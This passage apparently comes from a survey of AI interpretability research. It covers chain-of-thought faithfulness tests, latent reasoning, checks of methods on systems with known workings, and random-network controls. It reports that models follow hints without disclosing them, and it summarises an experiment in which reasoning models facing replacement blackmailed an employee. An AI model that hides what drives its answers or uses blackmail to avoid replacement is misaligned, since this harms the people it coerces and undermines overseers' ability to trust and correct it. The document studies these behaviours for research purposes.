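The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Responses that mention the professor but give other reasons for their answers could easily produce this difference.

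Young also compared the reasoning with the final response to the user. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which goes too far because the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short response leaves out most of the reasoning whether or not there is anything to hide.

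Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits a hint can be incomplete without misrepresenting the reasons it gives. On three small models, hint tests classified at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. But replacing the text with dots changed the answer for up to 60% of these texts, depending on the model and hint. Those texts therefore influenced the answer, though they may still describe the computation inaccurately.

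They also sampled many responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With a professor's hint, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each response has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses is already

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A model that conceals the hint 87% of the time would produce the same curve. Their basic objection is still right, because the hint test detects when a model omits a cause but not when it invents one.

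### Planting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint in the model's own reasoning instead of the question. They asked for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a first-person sentence into the reasoning about why the model should avoid that item. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

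| Model | Item still listed (extreme / plausible) | Reason disclosed (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so adding the sentence was clearly enough to change their answers. But it reads more like an instruction than a step of reasoning, and ordinary steps may have much less effect.

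The disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered responses, which would include those that did list the item and so had no omission to explain. This could greatly lower the rate for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, but it can't explain the near-zero rate for Qwen3-8B, which usually left the item out.

### Resampling one step

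Inserted sentences may look out of place to the model. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the alternative itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to long solutions of difficult mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they did the following:

1. Cut the text just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
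2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from S.
3. Cut the text just after S and generate another 100 continuations.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If p(a) is the share of continuations without S that give answer a, and q(a) is the share with S, then

importance = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The importance is zero when each answer's share is the same with and without S. If 90% of the answers are right without S and 50% with it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms.

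When the researchers interrupted the model to force an answer, sentences with calculations seemed to matter most. When they used resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more. This makes sense because a model that has decided to check a result will usually do the necessary sums whichever sentence comes next. The researchers tested only 20 solutions to ten problems, which they chose because the model solved them only some of the time.

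The removed idea can also return later in the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly until it no longer reappeared. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model faced replacement and could blackmail an employee. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the employee. Plans to use the employee's secret were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

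The result for self-preservation is useful because a reader might well have taken these sentences for the motive. But the motive might still be present in the activations without appearing in the text. The result for plans is partly produced by the method, which keeps only texts in which the plan never returns. Those texts are unlikely to end in blackmail for any reason.

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. The handwritten sentences barely changed the final rate of blackmail, while some resampled ones eliminated it. Yet the handwritten sentences changed the plan in the nearby text 64.7% of the time, almost as often as the resampled ones (67.4%). The models must often have returned to their original plan later, so measuring only the final decision would have missed the effect.

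The same method helps explain how an unmentioned hint works. The researchers took 40 texts in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They gave the first few sentences of each to the same model without the hint, let it finish 100 times, and repeated this with longer openings. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The hinted texts also contained "Wait", a common sign of reconsideration, 30% less often than texts written without a hint. The hint had influenced the answer through many small choices in the text.

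### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning models reason without writing out their intermediate steps. For a fixed number of steps, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model turns them into a token and processes that token. Researchers call the fed-back activations latent thoughts.

Earlier studies had found patterns in latent thoughts that looked like reasoning. In Coconut, a model trained to follow links through a graph, the thoughts seemed to represent several possible paths and then narrow them down. Researchers could decode intermediate results from the thoughts of CODI, which was trained on arithmetic.

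In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in control models. They built these controls, and their versions of Coconut and CODI, from GPT-2 small. One control had Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding activations back. It showed the same narrowing of paths as Coconut, and the researchers could decode intermediate results from it more often than from CODI. The patterns therefore don't show that feeding activations back produces a search or a sequence of calculations.

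The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy:

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's latent thoughts were important for arithmetic but unnecessary for the graph task, even though the search pattern there had seemed to suggest that they mattered. Part of the drop in arithmetic performance may come from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for.

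In the last row, arithmetic surprisingly improved without the thoughts. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latent ones, but for this version it sometimes included examples from other stages, so the model may write out more of its working when the thoughts are missing. Activation patching shows that the thoughts could still control the answer. When the researchers ran the model on a different problem but restored all the thoughts from the original one, its output moved strongly towards the original answer.

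On the graph task, patching the thoughts had no effect in any of the models. Aswal and colleagues argue that Coconut's thoughts still have some influence, because amplifying the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random directions. But the effect appeared only at high strengths (the test went up to 100 times the normal value), and removing the same directions did not reduce accuracy. Such extreme activations could easily activate a pathway that Coconut never uses when it solves these problems.

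## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers cannot check whether an explanation of a trained network is correct unless they know how the network works. They have therefore tried the methods on a computer chip whose design is known and on networks built to follow a known algorithm.

### Donkey Kong transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that add numbers. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this reconstruction could run real games while recording the state of every transistor.

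Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, so the games only started up. First, they counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond most to certain edges. But none of the five shown as examples was directly involved in setting the brightness. The researchers suspect that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

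They then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Result | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

It would be a mistake to call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", because the chip has no part devoted to any game. Its transistors carry out general operations, such as addition, and a game fails if its opening instructions happen to need the disabled transistor. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list. The experiment correctly identified transistors that a game needs to start, but it did not show what they do.

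Other methods had partial success. One used the timing of activity to infer which regions of the chip influence each other. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method recovered the chip's clock signal from the combined activity of all the transistors. Neither came close to explaining how the processor carries out an instruction.

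One objection is that a small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and networks learn. The chip also has much less redundancy than most networks, since 44% of its transistors are each needed to run any of the three games. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

A second objection is that better experiments might have succeeded, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. Even starting a game uses many operations at once. If the chip had repeated a single addition, disabling transistors could have shown which ones it needs for addition. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could also have looked for one. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using these methods without a specific hypothesis than against the methods themselves. It also lacked a numerical score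 for how much each method had found. Later tests on artificial networks added one.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights without any training. The programs use only operations that a transformer can perform. Calculations on a single token become MLPs, and operations that combine information from several tokens become attention heads.

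One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average from the attention head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The compiler gives every variable its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers know what each number means and can compare a method's explanation with the program. But this makes compiled networks unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition.

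To make compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that forced the variables to share a smaller stream. The program above then needed only six numbers per token instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network used a separate number for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as the size of a single number. The researchers therefore no longer had an exact description of the network's workings to check results against. They describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", not full validation.

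### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoided this problem by training networks to keep a chosen circuit. They used the test behind interchange-intervention accuracy as a training goal, penalising the network whenever swapping activations didn't have the effect the known algorithm predicted.

That alone isn't enough, because components outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. The researchers therefore also swapped those components' activations and penalised any change in the output. They made 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 name circuit. In the example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

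Each method ranked the connections between components, and AUROC measured how well the ranking separated the true circuit from the rest. On 16 of the networks, two methods did best, with no significant difference between them: ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, and a method that estimates each connection's effect with Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients did poorly, as did a method that learns which components to keep.

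The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test, and such small gradients would put the plain gradient method at a disadvantage. The answer key is also imperfect. Zero ablation of components outside the circuit had an effect, although mean ablation did not. Training penalises these components only if swapping them changes the output, so they can still supply a constant that the network needs.

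### Scoring methods without an answer key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods mostly on ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the main score uses faithfulness, the share of the logit difference that survives when only the circuit is left intact. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the connections, then

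circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The best score is 0, and a method scores 0.2 if its circuits have a faithfulness of either 0.8 or 1.2 at every size.

The benchmark also includes one network trained to follow a known circuit for the name task. The table compares some of the results on that task:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
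|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradients, by connection | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients on activations, by connection | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Plain gradients, by component | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Patching each connection had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit in a different network. A method's faithfulness on one network is therefore little evidence that it will find the right connections in another. Mueller and colleagues note that patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and that it can miss connections that matter only together. Plain gradients did much better here than in InterpBench. Small differences in AUROC mean little, because it was measured on a single small network, where random rankings scored 0.44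 instead of the expected 0.5.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions using the proposed algorithm, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

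Alignment search for the carry in Llama's addition reached 65% accuracy at the best layer. Without knowing how Llama adds, we cannot tell whether the method missed the carry or the model does not add by carrying.

Finding the right components also doesn't explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced a benchmark for explaining components, with 84 known circuits and 163 components whose roles are known. An AI agent receives one of the circuits and has to explain the role of each component.

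Another recent test raises doubts about the cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studied a small logic network whose steps the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step links that produced the same behaviour. The direct links from Dallas to Austin in Claude's graph might therefore be a product of the tool. The evidence for the intermediate step through Texas is more secure, because Lindsey and colleagues also tested that step on Claude itself.

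### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that whatever it learns is easier to read, instead of imposing a known algorithm. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

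The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They fixed activations outside the circuit at their means. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

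One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

The whole circuit has nine connections between 12 nodes, which are neurons or similarly small parts.

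Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. If each open bracket counts as 1, two among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and the complete model did fail. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low loss in the isolated circuit, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an unexpected mistake in the complete model.

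### Readable but unfaithful circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But four further tests suggested the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

1. **A nonsense task:** Drori searched for a circuit that continued sentences about boys with "is" and sentences about girls with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".
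2. **Missing attention:** To choose the pronoun, one head in the complete model attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every token. This still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names.
3. **Changed roles:** One node identified questions in the circuit but not in the complete model.
4. **Different generalisation:** In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time in such cases.

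The nonsense task shows most clearly what can go wrong. Suppose three nodes add 3, −3 and 1 to the score for an answer, for a total of 1. Removing the first lowers the total to −2, and removing the second raises it to 4. A search that chooses which of thousands of nodes to remove can therefore produce behaviour that the complete network doesn't have.

The final rescaling, which offsets part of an ablation, can also help a small circuit reach a low loss. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits with the same loss were much larger. Fixing the scale improved generalisation to same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

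It is less clear how far the objection applies to OpenAI's own circuits. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of means because this usually gave smaller circuits, and acknowledges that means might have given more faithful ones. One commenter on Drori's post had generally found that means gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles and attention "very crisp". Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits were not fully faithful by a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with any value they take on real data. Their successful prediction about long lists still supports the bracket circuit. Drori concludes that the method used to find circuits is flawed, but that the sparse training may not be.

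Another commenter proposed a stricter search, in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an adversary then chooses which of the others to ablate to maximize the loss. A circuit that passes can't depend on a convenient choice of removals. However, the adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit fail.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for particular tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have understandable roles, far more than in dense models. The tests included OpenAI's and Drori's models. Examining single weights avoids choosing a convenient set of nodes to remove, but it doesn't show how the weights combine to produce an answer.

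### From small networks to large ones

A method that can't find the right circuit in Gupta and colleagues' small networks might still give faithful results in the most advanced language models, though they argue that it won't. Plain gradients, for example, may have failed on the small networks because of the unusual training. Success on these networks doesn't guarantee success on a large language model either, because each small network runs one algorithm, while a large language model performs a huge number of tasks with shared components.

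Some findings carry over to dense models. Gao and colleagues used the sparse circuit to predict a mistake with long lists, and dense models of similar ability made it too. This suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments show that the translated change can control the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model normally uses the same circuit.

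Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect them to match the most advanced models. Instead, they suggest training a bridged sparse model to explain only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

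## Random networks and rival explanations

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be false. Running a method on such a network is an easy way to catch false findings, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that incompatible explanations of a trained network can pass the same tests.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. This happened because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

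*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, though these correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. A simple probe also did better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

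A probe can succeed here even though BERT has learned nothing, because random weights scramble the input words without destroying the information in them. The word "gorgeous" starts from the same numbers every time, so it produces similar activations, and a probe can learn that these activations usually indicate a positive review.

### A test against random networks

Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore sets the bar too low. The paper proposes comparing it with probes on random networks instead:

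1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score T, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but new random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each copy, including training a new probe, and record the scores T₁ to T_B.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both counts because, if the trained network were just another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using fewer raises the lowest possible p. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

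The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks widened in the later layers, so BERT may have learned something about sentiment that this test was too weak to confirm. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers reliably beat those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it can be read from the word vectors and survives random layers.

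In a third experiment, researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. A probe using only the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers randomised the layers above the word vectors, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so training had added some geographical structure to what the word vectors already held.

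These experiments used different controls. The Pythia test kept the trained word vectors, so it measured only what the later layers added. Other possible controls include randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or rotating the activations at random. A rotation wouldn't affect an ordinary linear probe but would mix up the individual neurons, so it is a suitable control for claims about neurons.

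### Saliency maps that outlast the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had run this kind of check on image classifiers years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They tested saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the maps before and after.

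Maps based on plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

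Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were random, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, soon bore no relation to the originals. One reason is that such methods multiply a gradient by the input:

score of pixel i = xᵢ · gradientᵢ

In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so they score 0 whatever the weights are. The map then shows the shape of the digit even if the network can't recognise digits.

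In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but some of their maps would still have looked plausible to a person.

Later work disputed how much these tests prove. If an image contains only one object, good maps for two different networks may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that the original test also favours noisy maps, and can give a map a good score for changing even when the randomisation barely affects the network's output. A map of pure noise would pass if it depended on the weights. The tests are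 useful for finding methods that ignore the network, but they are a poor way to rank the other methods.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern, because researchers often judge them by how easily people or models can name their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature.

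Trained and random networks had similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word started from new random numbers.

One possible explanation is that text already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose that a word's activations x are a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

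Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active but in new directions, so an autoencoder may still be able to find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The features did differ in a way that the scores missed. For each feature, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

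entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. The study is therefore evidence against the usual scores, not evidence that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

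Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and making part of the autoencoder random. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Not all of the restricted versions were truly random. One let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with the random starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning.

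Their test on artificial data is easier to interpret because the true features are known. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that generated them.

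### Two explanations that both fit

Comparisons with random networks show which findings have nothing to do with training, but they can't help us choose between two explanations of the same trained network. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the available measurements and no incompatible explanation also fits them.

In the two-path example, one explanation is that the output reads h1, and another is that it reads h2. Zeroing everything outside the proposed circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and both explanations pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses an almost identical network and shows that setting one unit to 1 while A is 0 can distinguish the two explanations. In the table, a circuit that leaves out a unit predicts that changing that unit has no effect.

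| Explanation | Output when A = 1 | Output when A = 0 | A = 0, h1 set to 1 | A = 0, h2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output reads h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output reads h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output reads both; either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns fit all three explanations, while the last two leave only the third.

### Counting the rivals

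Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether its inputs A and B differ. They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first:** They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. They then labelled each unit with a logic gate, such as "A and B", that was consistent with its activations. There were about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.
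- **Algorithm first:** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the algorithms' variables under activation swaps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different ways to match them to the network.

A unit that adds two binary inputs, A and B, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will label the unit "A or B", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will label it "A and B". Both labels fit the activations, and combining such choices across units multiplies the possible interpretations. Some of the 45,000 interpretations therefore come from describing a graded signal with on-off labels.

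Some of the rival algorithms are also hard to regard as rivals. For another network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that fit. The first is "at least one, and not both". The second is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. Most people would probably call these two a single explanation. The other two formulas check "at least one" a second time. There is still a real ambiguity, of the same kind as h1 and h2, because two different units could each serve as "at least one".

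The counts may be inflated, but the problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units.

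The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few small layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits, each of which reproduces the full network's answers when joined to all the earlier layers. Nobody knows whether large language models have as many rival explanations, because they can't be searched exhaustively.

### Any algorithm in any network

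The number of explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may match an algorithm's variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the mapping, except that it must be reversible, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

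1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The two-path example shows how this can happen. An algorithm could first compute V, which is 1 if A and B differ, and then output 1 if V and B differ. Its output would always equal A, as the network's does, but the network never compares A with B.

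We can also describe the hidden activations by V and B instead of A and B, since each pair can be worked out from the other. V is 0 for the base input A = 0, B = 0 and 1 for the source input A = 0, B = 1. Swapping in the source's V gives V = 1 and B = 0, which translates back to A = 1 and B = 0. The hidden units become (1, 1, 0) and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does after the same swap. The two outputs match for all 16 pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%. However, the mapping, not the network, makes the comparison. A mapping that only rotates the activations can't achieve this.

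Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. On a version of the name task, a flexible mapping reached nearly perfect accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. It also worked on trained models too small to solve the task, which suggests that the fifth assumption isn't always needed. In the 410-million-parameter model, the mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

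The theorem doesn't apply if only linear mappings are allowed, but this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. The same trade-off led to control tasks for probes. Testing on new data can catch some false matches, since the flexible mapping failed on sentences with names absent from its training data. But other learned mappings worked on unseen inputs, so such tests don't fully solve the problem.

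### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds, with different remedies:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimation error:** the result is partly chance | The spots in the salmon's brain | Repeat with other data and random seeds, report the uncertainty, correct for multiple tests |
| **Misspecification:** no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | A linear formula for whether A and B differ | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
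| **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Reads h1" and "reads h2" | Intervene in more ways, restrict the permitted explanations, report all that still fit |
| **Mismatch:** the measurement isn't about the claim | Reading B from h3 and concluding that the network uses B | State the claim precisely and choose a control that tests it |

A random control often exposes a mismatch, but not in the last example. If training had created the copy of B in h3, the probe could score higher on the trained network than on every random network and the conclusion would still be false, which we could discover only by changing h3.

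The paper treats an explanation e as something that answers questions about the network, including what would happen after an intervention. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Asking more questions can only reduce the number of explanations with zero error, and permitting more kinds of explanation can only increase it. An unrestricted mapping permits so many that nearly every algorithm fits.

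### More interventions or simpler explanations

We could settle the two-path example with more interventions only because we already knew which units to change. In a large network, a second path may be active only on certain inputs, and researchers may not know which intervention would reveal it. Swapping activations is more informative than ablating everything outside a circuit, but Méloux and colleagues still found many rival explanations that scored perfectly on swaps.

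Another common answer is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This rules out a circuit that adds h3 to h1 for no reason. But "reads h1" and "reads h2" are equally simple, and because exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. Both are also simpler than the correct explanation, that either unit is enough, so preferring simplicity can lead to a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise very different explanation.

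### One true algorithm or a useful one

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that researchers should try to find it. Rival explanations don't refute this view, because the evidence may be too weak to show which is right. But a realist who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that excludes the others, and such evidence may not exist. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that make identical predictions.

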